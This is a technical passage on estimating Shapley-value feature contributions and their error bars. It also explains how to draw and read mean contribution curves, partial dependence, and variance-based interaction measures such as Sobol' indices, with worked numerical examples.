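If a simpler model resembles the black box and its exact contributions are easy to calculate, an analyst can measure how far the sampling misses on the simple model and subtract a similar error from the black-box estimate. Statisticians call this a control variate. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, applied it to feature contributions under the name ControlSHAP:

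corrected estimate = black-box estimate − α · (simple-model estimate − exact simple-model contribution)

Both estimates have to use the same random draws so that their errors are correlated. The best α is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the simple-model estimate. It multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates.

For independent features, the simple model is a second-order Taylor approximation, a quadratic function that matches the black box's value, slopes and curvature at x. Its contributions can be computed exactly from only those slopes and curvatures and the means and covariances of the features. The running example is quadratic, so the correction would remove all of the sampling error.

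Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on one simulated and four real data sets. They explained 40 instances of each and repeated every estimate 50 times. For the ordinary sampling method with independent features, the average variance reduction for the most important features ranged as follows:

| Model | Variance reduction across the five data sets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% to 83% |
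| Neural network | 4% to 76% |
| Random forest | 4% to 31% |

A 76% reduction means about a quarter of the samples give the same precision, while a 4% reduction is barely noticeable. The method gives weak results for random forests because their predictions change in steps. A forest therefore has no useful slopes, and the method has to estimate them from the change in prediction over a large step in each feature. This still treats the model as a black box but takes extra predictions. The method is a good option for smooth models, and computing ρ from the same draws shows whether it has helped.

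### Reusing every prediction and fitting a surrogate

Other recent estimators do not sample differences. Let v(Q) be the average prediction when the values in group Q are known. The Shapley value of feature i equals a weighted average of v over groups that contain i minus a weighted average of v over groups that do not. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2024) uses this in an algorithm called SVARM, which draws groups at random from two distributions, one for each average. Each value of v updates the estimates for many features.

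SVARM's estimates are unbiased, and the user can stop it at any time. Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that its variance is at most proportional to log n/(T − n), where T is the number of values of v it has used. They cite a bound proportional to n/T for sampling complete orders. A refined version of SVARM, which handles groups of each size separately and draws them without replacement, matched the best existing methods in their tests.

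The drawback of this approach is that v itself usually varies more than the difference between two neighbouring values of v. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) deal with this by fitting a surrogate model g to the sampled values of v. By additivity, the contribution from v equals the contribution from g plus the contribution from v − g. If g is linear or made of decision trees, its contribution is quick to calculate exactly. Sampling is then needed only for the remainder v − g, which is small if g fits well.

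If the same values are used to fit the surrogate and to correct it, the remainder looks smaller than it is. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, fit the surrogate on nine, correct it with the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for the correction. This cross-fitting makes the estimates unbiased. Skipping it made the tree version 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically increased the error by a factor of 1.8.

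In tests on eight data sets, each method could use 40 values of v per feature. The tree version's average error was 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, which samples complete orders. It was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method. With very few samples, the trees fitted poorly and Kernel SHAP did better.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that many estimators, including Kernel SHAP, behave as if they used a surrogate, even if they never fit one. To a first approximation, each estimator's mean squared error is the variance of a weighted remainder, divided by m. This has the same form as σ_i²/m, so halving the root mean squared error still takes four times as many samples. The estimators differ in how small they make the variance.

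Liu and colleagues' own method, EASE, is designed to minimise this variance directly. It uses 20% of the budget for a trial run, which fits a surrogate and estimates which group sizes leave the largest remainders. It then samples those sizes more often. EASE is similar to the 2013 adaptive method, but it divides the samples among group sizes instead of features.

EASE had the lowest error through most of the budget range on all six benchmarks, two of which measured the value of training data and four the contributions of features. The gains were clear for training data and images, but smaller on the three feature benchmarks with tabular data, where the regression-adjusted method came closest to EASE.

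In both papers, the tests with tabular features used a single reference instance as the background, so they do not show how these methods compare with the 2013 algorithm when the background instance also changes with every draw.

### Sampling groups without replacement

When there are few features, random sampling can draw the same group of features several times, and the repeats add no information. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) modifies Kernel SHAP so that it never draws a group twice. In two simulation studies on a life expectancy data set, with 5 and 16 features, the modified method was about as accurate as the R package shapr, which draws with replacement.

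Once a program has evaluated every group of features, the contributions are exact and their standard error should be 0. The usual bootstrap, which redraws from the sample with replacement and measures how much the estimate changes, does not give 0 in this case.

Aanes's symmetric bootstrap accounts for the fraction of groups already sampled. If the program has evaluated n of the N groups of a given size, each evaluated group appears in a redraw once with probability n/N, and otherwise either twice or not at all, with equal probability. With 20 of 40 groups evaluated, on average ten appear once, five twice and five not at all. When n equals N, every group always appears once, so the estimate never changes.

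Aanes compared these standard errors with the actual spread over 300 separate runs. With 16 features and 402 groups, the Symmetric bootstrap was accurate, while shapr's built-in bootstrap gave standard errors that were too small for most features. With 5 features, the Symmetric bootstrap's standard errors were sometimes slightly too low and shapr's were slightly too high. These results may not carry over to other settings because they come from one data set and are for conditional Shapley values.

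### Which methods suit a user who wants an error bar

An error bar is easiest to calculate when the sampled changes in prediction are independent. The simplest reliable method is to draw a new order and a new background instance each time, use that order for all features, and calculate the standard deviation of each feature's changes. To check whether one feature contributes more than another, the analyst can use the same samples, taking the difference between the two features' changes in each order and calculating the standard error of the average difference. Combining the two features' separate standard errors would be wrong, because changes within the same order are related.

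| Method | How to get the standard error |
|---|---|
| Separate draws for each feature, equal or adaptive | s_i/√m_i, where s_i is the standard deviation of the sampled differences |
| One order for all features | the same, with one difference per order |
| Orders chosen in pairs or sets | treat the average of each pair or set as one draw |
| Quasi-random sequence | repeat with several independently randomised sequences and compare the results |
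| Control variate | the ordinary standard error times √(1 − ρ²) |
| SVARM | combine the standard errors of its two averages |
| Regression-adjusted sampling and EASE | use the spread of the weighted remainders, or repeat the whole procedure |
| Kernel SHAP without replacement | the Symmetric bootstrap |

For a smooth model, a control variate is worth adding because it keeps the calculation simple. Goldwasser and Hooker found that the variance reductions they predicted from ρ closely matched those they observed. Surrogate methods are better for models whose predictions are slow or need a lot of computation, where the lower error justifies a more complicated error bar.

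A standard error measures only the variation between draws. Many programs choose background rows once and use all of them for every order, so the reported standard error leaves out the uncertainty from choosing those rows. In the running example with 200 random background rows, feature 3's change is the same in every order, so its standard error is 0, yet the estimate typically differs by about 0.04 from the contribution of 0.5 for the full uniform background. That standard error is complete if the user wants to compare the instance with those 200 rows, but if the rows represent a larger population, the user needs to draw new rows as well as new orders, or repeat the calculation with several sets of rows.

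## Drawing and reading the mean contribution curve

A contribution explains one prediction. To see how a model uses a feature over its whole range, an analyst can average the feature's contributions at each of its values and plot the averages as a mean contribution curve. The curve's height at the value q is ψ_i(q), the average of φ_i(x) over all instances x in which feature i equals q. If ψ is 60,000 euros at a floor area of 120 square metres, then that floor area adds an average of 60,000 euros to the predicted price.

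Applying this definition directly takes a lot of computation because each point on the curve averages the contributions from many instances, and a single contribution can take thousands of samples. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) showed that a much shorter calculation gives the same result if the features are independent.

### Why the orders drop out

The derivation begins by changing which instances the average covers. If the features are independent, the other features have the same distribution in instances with x_i = q as in all instances. The average can therefore cover every instance, with the value of feature i overwritten by q:

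ψ_i(q) = Σ_x p(x) · φ_i(x with x_i = q)

The next step writes φ_i as an average over orders O and background instances w, as in the sampling method:

ψ_i(q) = (1/n!) Σ_O Σ_x Σ_w p(x) p(w) · [f(h with h_i = q) − f(h)]

Here h is the hybrid instance with x's values for the features before i in O and w's values for the rest.

For any fixed order, x and w are two separate random draws, and h takes each of its values from one or the other. When the features are independent, a patchwork like this has the same distribution as a single draw from the background. The sums over x and w therefore collapse into one sum over instances z, each with weight p(z). The order O no longer appears in the result, so all n! orders give the same value, and so does their average:

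ψ_i(q) = Σ_z p(z) · [f(z with z_i = q) − f(z)] = E[f(X with X_i = q)] − E[f(X)]

Both steps need independent features, and the formula can fail without them.

We can check the short formula on the model x1 OR x2. When x1 = 1, the first feature contributes 1/8 if x2 = 1 and 3/8 if x2 = 0, which averages to 1/4. The short formula gives the same value. Setting x1 to 1 makes every prediction 1, and subtracting the average prediction of 3/4 leaves 1/4.

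The first term of the short formula, E[f(X with X_i = q)], is the partial dependence function, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. It is the average prediction when feature i is set to q for every instance. The mean contribution curve is this function minus the average prediction. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, list centred partial dependence and the average Shapley value at a given feature value as separate ways of estimating a feature's effect. The two curves are the same when the features are independent. Partial dependence is easier to estimate because, as Asashiba and colleagues note, averaging Shapley values from a finite data set requires smoothing.

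Averaging the contributions removes information about interactions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) shows that a single Shapley value includes a share of every interaction that involves the feature, whereas a partial dependence curve contains only the feature's main effect. In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x3, the contribution of x1 is x1·x2/2, which averages to 0 over x2 at every value of x1.

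When the features are independent, the older method of changing one feature at a time produces the same mean curve as varying all subsets of features. In the OR model with x1 = 1, the one-at-a-time method gives the first feature a contribution of 0 when x2 = 1 and 1/2 when x2 = 0, and these also average to 1/4. Varying all subsets still matters for explaining single predictions.

### Drawing the curve

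To draw the curve for feature i:

1. Choose a grid of G values of the feature.
2. Draw m rows from the background distribution and record the model's prediction for each one.
3. For each grid value q, set feature i to q in all m rows, leave the other features as they are, and query the model again.
4. Subtract each row's original prediction from its new prediction.
5. Average the m differences at each grid value and plot the averages against q.

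Here is the calculation for x1 in the running example, with three rows and three grid values. The model does not use x4, so the table omits it.

| Row (x1, x2, x3) | Original prediction | Difference at q = −1 | Difference at q = 0 | Difference at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.4, 0.8, 0.2) | −0.12 | −0.48 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| (0.6, −0.5, −0.1) | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
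| Average | | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The averages lie on a line with a slope of 0.2, but the true curve is flat at 0. The slope is the sample average of x2, which happens to be 0.2 in these three rows. With 200 rows, the slope would typically be wrong by about 0.04.

Using the same rows at every grid value keeps sampling noise from distorting the shape of the curve. For x3, the difference in each row is q − x3, so the estimated curve is q minus the average of x3 in the sample. Its slope is exactly right, and the only error is a vertical shift of about 0.04 with 200 rows. If the analyst instead drew 200 new rows for each of 21 evenly spaced grid values, each point would have its own error of about 0.04, while the true curve rises by only 0.1 between points. On average, nearly one of the 20 steps would then go down instead of up.

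Subtracting the curve's own average over the grid values also removes the vertical shift. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that a centred curve has no estimation variance if the feature has no interactions in the model. If the feature does have interactions, the variance falls in proportion to 1/m.

Reusing rows makes the errors at different grid values correlated, so a curve can look smooth and still be wrong, like the tilted line in the table. Redrawing the curve with a second set of rows is a simple check.

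Every feature uses the same original predictions, so drawing the curves for n features takes m(nG + 1) model calls. The running example has n = 4 features, G = 21 grid values and m = 200 rows, so it takes 17,000 calls.

Heiß and colleagues recommend using quantiles of the feature as grid points rather than equally spaced values. Quantiles put more points where there are more data, so a plain average over the grid approximates the average over the data. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, also mention randomly selected observed values as a common choice. Plotting software usually joins the points with straight lines, which turns a sudden jump into a short slope. A finer grid around the jump locates it more precisely. A categorical feature needs no grid because each category has its own average.

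The rows can come from the training data or from held-out data. Held-out rows are better in theory, because an overfitted model may behave differently on its training rows. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, however, the bias from using training data was negligible, and having more rows mattered more. This favours training data when the held-out set is small.

### Reading sign, slope, steps and flat stretches

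All the curves are in the units of the prediction, so their heights are comparable if they share a vertical scale. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw the mean curve in black and the standard deviation of the sampled differences in grey.

Feature values where the curve is above zero raise the average prediction, and those where it is below zero lower it. Where the curve crosses zero depends on the background. In an additive model, a new background moves the curve up or down without changing its shape, but if the feature interacts with others, the shape can change too.

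The slope of the curve is the change in the average prediction per unit of the feature. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals. The prediction rises with temperature up to about 20 degrees Celsius, levels off, and drops slightly around 30. It changes little with humidity up to 60% and falls above that. These patterns describe the model, so they may reflect correlations in the data rather than causal effects.

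A step in the curve means the prediction changes suddenly when the feature crosses some value. Models built from decision trees produce steps because each split compares a feature with a threshold. The chapter also compares a random forest with a logistic regression, both trained to predict the sex of penguins from their body measurements, and the forest's curves are much more rugged. A step in a tree model's curve is therefore weak evidence of a real threshold in the data unless the predictions of other types of model also change quickly at about the same value.

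A flat stretch can mean that the feature has no effect over that range or that the model had little training data there. In the bicycle model, predicted rentals do not fall as the wind speed rises from 25 to 35 km/h, although most people would expect fewer cyclists in a stronger wind. There are few training data in this range. Marks along the horizontal axis that show where the data lie help readers avoid overinterpreting such stretches.

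### Adding the curves up

For an additive model, the mean contribution curves and the average prediction are enough to rebuild every prediction. Suppose f(x) = β0 + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn). Setting feature i to q changes only its own term, so ψ_i(q) = f_i(q) − E[f_i(X_i)]. Summing ψ_i(x_i) over all features and adding the average prediction cancels the expectations and leaves f(x).

The linear model f = 2x1 − 3x2 + 4 predicts 4 at (1/2, 1/3). If both features are uniform on [−1, 1], the average prediction is 4 and the curves are 2q and −3q, so the contributions at this point are 1 and −1, and 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. If the features are uniform on [0, 1] instead, the average prediction is 3.5 and the curves are 2q − 1 and −3q + 1.5, so the contributions are 0 and 0.5, and 3.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 4. Changing the background distribution changes the average prediction and the contributions, but not their sum.

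To make a prediction from a chart of contribution curves, the reader finds each feature's value on its curve, reads off the contribution, adds the contributions, and converts the sum into a prediction on a separate scale. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the chart a quasi-nomogram because a nomogram is used with only a straightedge and a pencil, while this chart also requires addition. Doctors use charts of this kind to estimate a patient's prognosis, usually from no more than ten variables. If a curve only rises or only falls, a single labelled axis can replace it.

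In their 2018 chapter, Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that curves drawn by treating any generalised additive model as a black box reproduce its predictions exactly. Such a model is additive after a fixed transformation of its output, for example from a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The analyst has to know the transformation and apply it to the predictions before averaging. The result holds for any background distribution, so the analyst can choose one that is easy to sample from.

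One of their examples is a naive Bayes classifier trained on data about the Titanic's passengers. The model is additive in the log-odds. The black-box curves give −1.15 for being male, −0.44 for being an adult and +1.03 for travelling first class. The sum is −0.56, which corresponds to a 45% chance of survival on the conversion scale. The data mining program Orange, which can use the structure of a naive Bayes model, assigns different points to the three values but also gives about 45%.

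The curves can still serve as an additive approximation of a model that is not additive, with some loss of accuracy. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured this loss as the root mean squared difference between the approximation's predictions and the model's, using two artificial problems with features uniform on [0, 1] and 1,000 training instances each. The bagged trees in the table average the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data.

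| Target | Model | Error of the model | Error of the stand-in | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5·A1 − 1.5·A2 | neural network | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.5·A1 − 1.5·A2 | linear regression | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| sin(2π·A1) + A2 | bagged regression trees | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| sin(2π·A1) + A2 | linear regression | 0.43 | 0.43 | about 0 |

The neural network's stand-in differs from the network by 0.007, or about 1.5% of the target's standard deviation of 0.46. It also predicts the target better than the network does. Štrumbelj and Kononenko recommend considering the stand-in as a replacement for the model in such cases, since it is more accurate and easier to understand. But both targets in these tests are additive, so any interactions the models learned were mistakes, and averaging over the other features removed them. When the target contains real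 interactions, averaging removes those too.

In the last row of the table, the stand-in for linear regression matches the model almost perfectly, but the model itself is poor because a straight line cannot follow a sine wave. A small difference between stand-in and model shows only that the curves describe the model well.

A more realistic test used 958 basketball matches from the 2007/08 NBA season and six statistics on the two teams' shooting, turnovers and rebounds. Logistic regression was the most accurate of four classifiers, predicting the winner in 69.4% of matches, compared with 60% for always choosing the home team. Because logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the quasi-nomogram represented the model without loss.

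Asashiba and colleagues use the uninterpreted variation ratio, which is easier to compare across models. It is the mean squared difference between model and stand-in, divided by the variance of the model's predictions. Their R package, midr, fits an additive stand-in to minimize this ratio. If the features are independent, the mean contribution curves already achieve the minimum. In the OR model, the stand-in predicts 5/4 at (1, 1), 3/4 when exactly one feature is 1, and 1/4 at (0, 0). Every prediction is off by 1/4, and the ratio is 1/3.

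### A decision tree and a neural network on the same rule

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the curves to compare a decision tree and a neural network on an artificial data set with 2,000 instances and five numeric features. The class is 1 if A1 > 0.5, A2 > 0.7 or A3 < 0.4, and 0 otherwise. A4 and A5 do not affect the class. The two classifiers predicted the class about equally well.

It helps to work out first what the curves of a perfect model look like. If the features are uniform on [0, 1], all three conditions fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the average prediction is 0.79. The curves are then:

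| Feature | Contribution where the condition holds | Contribution where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| A2 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| A3 | 0.21 | −0.14 |

Meeting any one condition makes the class certain, so the curves for the features that have a condition all share the same upper level, but their lower levels differ. A2 meets its condition least often, so learning that its condition is not met lowers the average prediction the least. The curves for A4 and A5 are flat at zero.

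The decision tree's curves have this step shape. The neural network's curves change from negative to positive in the same places, but smoothly, and its curves for A4 and A5 are not quite flat. The network has slightly overfitted the data by learning small effects for these two irrelevant features. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew enough samples to keep the error of each contribution below 0.0001 with 99.9% probability. The two models had similar accuracy, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference. With real data, an analyst would not know that A4 and A5 were irrelevant and therefore could not be sure that such small effects were mistakes.

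The curves show where the three thresholds are but do not reproduce the predictions, because the rule is not additive. When all three conditions hold, the curves add up to a probability of 1.42, and when none holds, they add up to 0.35 instead of 0. For the perfect model, the uninterpreted variation ratio is 44%.

The contributions to a single prediction can also differ greatly from the curves. Kononenko and colleagues explain the instance (0.47, 0.82, 0.53, 0.58, 0.59), in which only A2 meets its condition. (They print the third condition as A3 > 0.5, but the negative contribution they report for A3 fits A3 < 0.4.) For the perfect model, the exact contributions are −0.13 for A1, 0.43 for A2 and −0.09 for A3. A2's contribution is twice the height of its curve because A2 alone makes the class 1 in this instance, whereas in many others it shares the credit with A1 or A3.

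### The curves of the running example

In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x3 with an unused x4, setting x3 to q gives an average prediction of q, so the curve for x3 is the line ψ_3(q) = q. Setting x1 to q gives an average prediction of q·E[x2] + E[x3], which is 0 for every q because x2 and x3 both average 0, so the curve for x1 is flat. The curve for x2 is flat for the same reason, and the curve for x4 is flat because the model ignores x4.

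Three of the four curves are therefore identical, although two of those three features matter a great deal. The prediction rises with x1 in rows where x2 is positive and falls in rows where x2 is negative, and these effects cancel exactly in the mean. The cancellation depends on the background as well as the model. If x2 were uniform on [0, 1] instead, the curve for x1 would be a line with a slope of 1/2.

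The additive stand-in for the running example is x3. At (0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9), it predicts −0.3, while the model predicts 0.1. Its uninterpreted variation ratio is 1/4.

In practice, with 200 rows, the estimated curves for x1 and x2 would be straight lines with slopes of roughly 0.04, positive or negative, while the curve for x4 would be exactly zero everywhere because every sampled difference is zero. A reader who saw only the mean curves could easily dismiss these slight slopes as sampling noise and drop x1 and x2 along with x4.

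## Reading the standard deviation

In the running example, the mean curves do not distinguish x1 and x2 from the unused x4, but the horizontal grey lines that Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw beside the curves do. The height of a grey line is a standard deviation, which they read as the feature's overall importance. They describe this standard deviation in two ways, one of which gives a height of 0.471 for x1 and the other 0.167.

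### Two descriptions of the grey line

Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the grey line in two ways in their 2013 paper. When they derive the mean curve, they define the line as the standard deviation of the sampled differences, f(x with x_i = q) − f(x). Kononenko and colleagues add that the samples come from all values of the feature, so the line has a single height. Later in the 2013 paper, when Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain how to read the plots, they describe the line as "the standard deviation of its contributions". They keep this second definition in their 2018 chapter, where a feature's importance is the variance of its local contributions, the values φ_i(x) for individual instances, and the grey line is the square root of that variance.

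A contribution is the average of many sampled differences, and averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. The two descriptions therefore give different heights. A program could also calculate a separate standard deviation of the sampled differences at each value q. That makes three quantities:

- the pointwise deviation, which is the standard deviation of the sampled differences at one value q
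- the pooled deviation, which is the standard deviation of the sampled differences over all values of the feature
- the Shapley deviation, which is the standard deviation of the contributions φ_i(x) across instances

None of these standard deviations is a standard error, so drawing more samples does not make them shrink towards zero. They are not error bands for the mean curve, and they do not measure how much retraining the model would change the curve.

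### Splitting the variance of the predictions

The variance of the predictions helps explain what each standard deviation measures. The prediction for any instance equals the average prediction plus the interactions I(u) of all groups of features u. Statisticians call this split the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces the version for independent features to a 1948 theorem by Hoeffding.

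Each I(u) varies from one instance to the next. Let σ_u² be its variance. If the features are independent, the interactions of different groups are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

Var(f) = Σ σ_u²

In the running example, f = x1·x2 + x3, only two groups have a nonzero variance. The pair x1 and x2 has variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and x3 alone has variance 1/3. These add up to 4/9, which is the square of the standard deviation, 2/3.

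The main-effect variance V_i of feature i is the variance of its mean contribution curve over the feature's values, and it equals σ_u² for the group that contains only feature i. The total-effect variance T_i is the average variance of the prediction when only feature i varies, and it equals the sum of σ_u² over all groups that contain feature i. For x1, V is 0 and T is 1/9, while for x3 both are 1/3.

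The difference T_i − V_i is the variance due to interactions that involve feature i. It is zero only if the feature has no interactions.

### What the three deviations measure

Write Z for the values of all features except i, and let

a_i(q, Z) = f(q, Z) − E[f(X_i, Z)],

where the expectation runs over the values of feature i. This is the effect of setting feature i to q in one particular row, compared with the row's average over all values of the feature. Its mean over Z is the mean curve ψ_i(q). Its standard deviation over Z is the heterogeneity H_i(q), which is zero at every q if nothing interacts with feature i.

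A sampled difference at q is f(q, Z) − f(X_i, Z). The row's average cancels, which leaves

a_i(q, Z) − a_i(X_i, Z).

The first term has variance H_i(q)². The second has variance T_i, because it is the variation that remains when only feature i changes. For any fixed Z the second term averages zero, so the two terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. The variance of the sampled differences at q is therefore

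T_i + H_i(q)².

T_i appears because each sampled difference starts from a random value of feature i. This part is present at every q, even in an additive model.

For the pooled deviation, q also varies at random, so a sampled difference compares two independent values of feature i in the same row. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the pooled variance is 2T_i.

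Over all q and Z, a_i has variance T_i. Variation of the mean curve accounts for V_i of this, and variation around the curve accounts for the rest, so the average of H_i(q)² is T_i − V_i.

The Shapley deviation needs one more step. Each group's interaction is split equally among its members, so φ_i(x) is the sum of I(u)/|u| over the groups that contain feature i. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) makes the same connection between SHAP values and functional ANOVA for independent features. Dividing a quantity by |u| divides its variance by |u|², so the variance of the contributions is

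Σ σ_u²/|u|², summed over the groups u that contain feature i.

The formula holds for the model x1 OR x2. The contribution of x1 is 1/8, 3/8, −1/8 or −3/8, depending on the instance, and these four equally likely values have variance 5/64. The main effect of x1 and the interaction each have variance 1/16, so the formula also gives 1/16 + 1/4 × 1/16 = 5/64.

### The running example

| Quantity | x1 and x2 | x3 | x4 |
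|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the mean curve, √V_i | 0 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Pointwise deviation | 0.333 at q = 0, rising to 0.667 at q = ±1 | 0.577 everywhere | 0 |
| Pooled deviation, √(2T_i) | 0.471 | 0.816 | 0 |
| Shapley deviation | 0.167 | 0.577 | 0 |

Setting x1 to q has the effect q·x2 in a row, so H_1(q)² is q²/3 and the pointwise variance is 1/9 + q²/3. Setting x3 to q has the same effect in every row, so H_3(q) is zero.

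All three deviations separate x1 from the unused x4, which the mean curves could not do. They differ in how much importance they give x1 relative to x3. The pooled deviation for x1 is 58% of x3's, but the Shapley deviation for x1 is only 29% of x3's.

The pooled and Shapley deviations can rank features in opposite orders. In the model x1·x2 + 0.4·x3, the pooled deviation is 0.471 for x1 and 0.327 for x3, whereas the Shapley deviation is 0.167 for x1 and 0.231 for x3. Štrumbelj and Kononenko suggest in their 2018 chapter that importance can be used to select features. For that purpose the pooled deviation gives the better order, because averaging x1 out of the model changes the predictions by a mean squared amount of T_1 = 0.111, compared with 0.053 for x3.

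The two deviations are also easy to mix up in a program. Over random instances, the individual samples that go into a contribution have variance 2T_i, and their averages have the smaller Shapley variance. If a program averages m samples per contribution, the standard deviation it reports lies between the two deviations. For x1 it is 0.471 with one sample per instance, 0.217 with ten and 0.172 with a hundred, and it approaches 0.167 as the sampling noise disappears.

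### What the height of the line says about interactions

A feature can have a high grey line without interacting with others. In an additive model, a sampled difference is f_i(q) − f_i(X_i), which varies because X_i varies. The pointwise deviation is then the same at every q and equals the standard deviation of f_i(X_i). In the running example, x3 has the highest line under both descriptions even though it is the only feature that acts alone.

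A change in the pointwise deviation from one q to another shows an interaction, because T_i is constant and only H_i(q) can vary. Part of an observed change may be sampling noise, but a clear pattern, such as the V shape for x1, is good evidence of an interaction.

The reverse does not hold, because the pointwise deviation can be constant even when features interact. In the model sign(x1)·x2, for example, x1 only determines whether x2 raises or lowers the prediction. For every q except 0, the effect of setting x1 to q is x2 or −x2, so H_1(q)² is 1/3 and the pointwise deviation is 0.816. The additive model √2·x1 has the same pointwise deviation. Only the mean curves differ, with a flat curve for the first model and a sloping line for the second.

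This also happens in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example with a threshold condition on each of A1, A2 and A3. A perfect model of that rule has the following values:

| Feature | √V_i | Pointwise, condition met | Pointwise, condition not met | Pooled | Shapley | Share of T_i due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.210 | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.458 | 0.240 | 58% |
| A2 | 0.137 | 0.407 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 0.168 | 70% |
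| A3 | 0.171 | 0.407 | 0.347 | 0.410 | 0.203 | 65% |

Interactions account for more than half of A1's total effect, but its pointwise standard deviation is the same on both sides of the threshold because A1 meets its condition exactly half the time. The standard deviations of A2 and A3 jump at their thresholds.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko conclude from the grey lines for their decision tree that A1, A2 and A3 are equally important. For a perfect model, the three features' deviations differ under both definitions, although the pooled deviations are closer together. The table can also be used to tell which deviation a plot shows. Where A1 is above its threshold, its mean curve is at 0.21. A grey line just above 0.21 would be the Shapley deviation, and one more than twice as high as the mean curve would be the pooled deviation.

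At the end of their 2018 chapter, Štrumbelj and Kononenko remark that "non-additivity is straightforward to detect from the variability". Whether this is true depends on which variability they mean. It is true of the spread of contributions among instances that share a value of the feature, because in an additive model those instances all have the same contribution, so any real spread indicates an interaction. For x1 in the running example, the contribution at q is q·x2/2, and its spread grows from 0 at q = 0 to 0.289 at q = ±1.

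The contributions in such a comparison must be estimated precisely, because sampling noise also increases their standard deviation. With 100 samples each, the estimated contributions of x3 at a single value would have a standard deviation of about 0.06, even though the exact contributions are identical.

If the remark refers to the height of the grey line, it is wrong, because that height combines the feature's own effect with its interactions. To separate the two, the analyst needs a second number to compare with the height.

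### Comparing half the pooled variance with the curve's variance

A safe check for interactions compares T_i, which is half the pooled variance, with V_i, the variance of the mean curve over the feature's values. If they are equal, the feature has no interactions. If T_i is larger, the difference is the variance due to the feature's interactions, and dividing it by T_i gives their share of the feature's total effect. In the running example, T_1 is 0.111 and V_1 is 0, so the share for x1 is 100%. For x3, both are 0.333, so the share is 0%.

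The check requires no extra predictions if the analyst has already drawn the mean curve, since the program has queried the model for m rows at each of G grid values. The steps are:

1. For each row, calculate the variance of its predictions over the grid values.
2. Average these variances over the rows. This estimates T_i.
3. Calculate the variance of the mean curve over the same grid values. This estimates V_i.
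4. Subtract the second estimate from the first and divide by the first.

Step 1 does the same job as the pooled variance, because the variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two random draws from it. Its advantage is that it compares every grid value with every other one, instead of with the row's original value. If a feature has no interactions, the rows' curves differ only by a vertical shift, so the two variances are equal and the gap is exactly zero. Half the pooled variance from 200 random pairs would typically differ from T_3 = 0.333 by about 0.03, and that error could be mistaken for a weak interaction.

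Suppose three rows have x2 values of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and the grid for x1 is −1, 0 and 1. The row variances are 0.427, 0.167 and 0.060, with an average of 0.218. The mean curve is a line with a slope of 0.2 and a variance of 0.027. Interactions therefore account for an estimated 88% of the total effect of x1. For x3, every row and the mean curve have a variance of 0.667, so the interaction share is 0%.

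The estimate for x1 is below the true 100% because the mean curve in a small sample is slightly tilted. On average, this tilt adds (T_i − V_i)/m to the estimate of V_i. With m = 200 rows, the error is 0.5% of T_i − V_i, which is small enough to ignore.

The grid has to match the feature's distribution. In the three-row example, the grid values −1, 0 and 1 have a variance of 2/3, twice that of a uniform feature, so both variances come out too large. A grid of quantiles avoids this error.

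The result also depends on the scale of the predictions. An analyst who applies the check to the probabilities from a logistic regression will find interactions. They are real for a reader who cares about probabilities, but they disappear on the log-odds scale.

Redrawn plots can replace the single grey line with two, at √V_i and √T_i. The two lines coincide for a feature without interactions and move apart as interactions become more important. In older plots that show the pooled deviation, the grey line for a feature without interactions should be √2, or about 1.41, times the standard deviation of the black curve. A higher line indicates that the feature interacts with others, but not which ones.

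### Sobol' indices

The quantities V_i and T_i come from global sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input of a computer simulation affects its output. Ilya Sobol' introduced measures of this kind in the early 1990s. Dividing V_i by the total variance gives the first-order Sobol' index, and dividing T_i by it gives the total-order index. In the running example, the first-order indices are 0%, 0%, 75% and 0%, and the total-order indices are 25%, 25%, 75% and 0%.

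The first-order indices add up to 75%. The remaining 25% comes from the interaction between x1 and x2 and equals the uninterpreted variation ratio of the additive stand-in. The total-order indices add up to 125% because the interaction counts once for x1 and once for x2.

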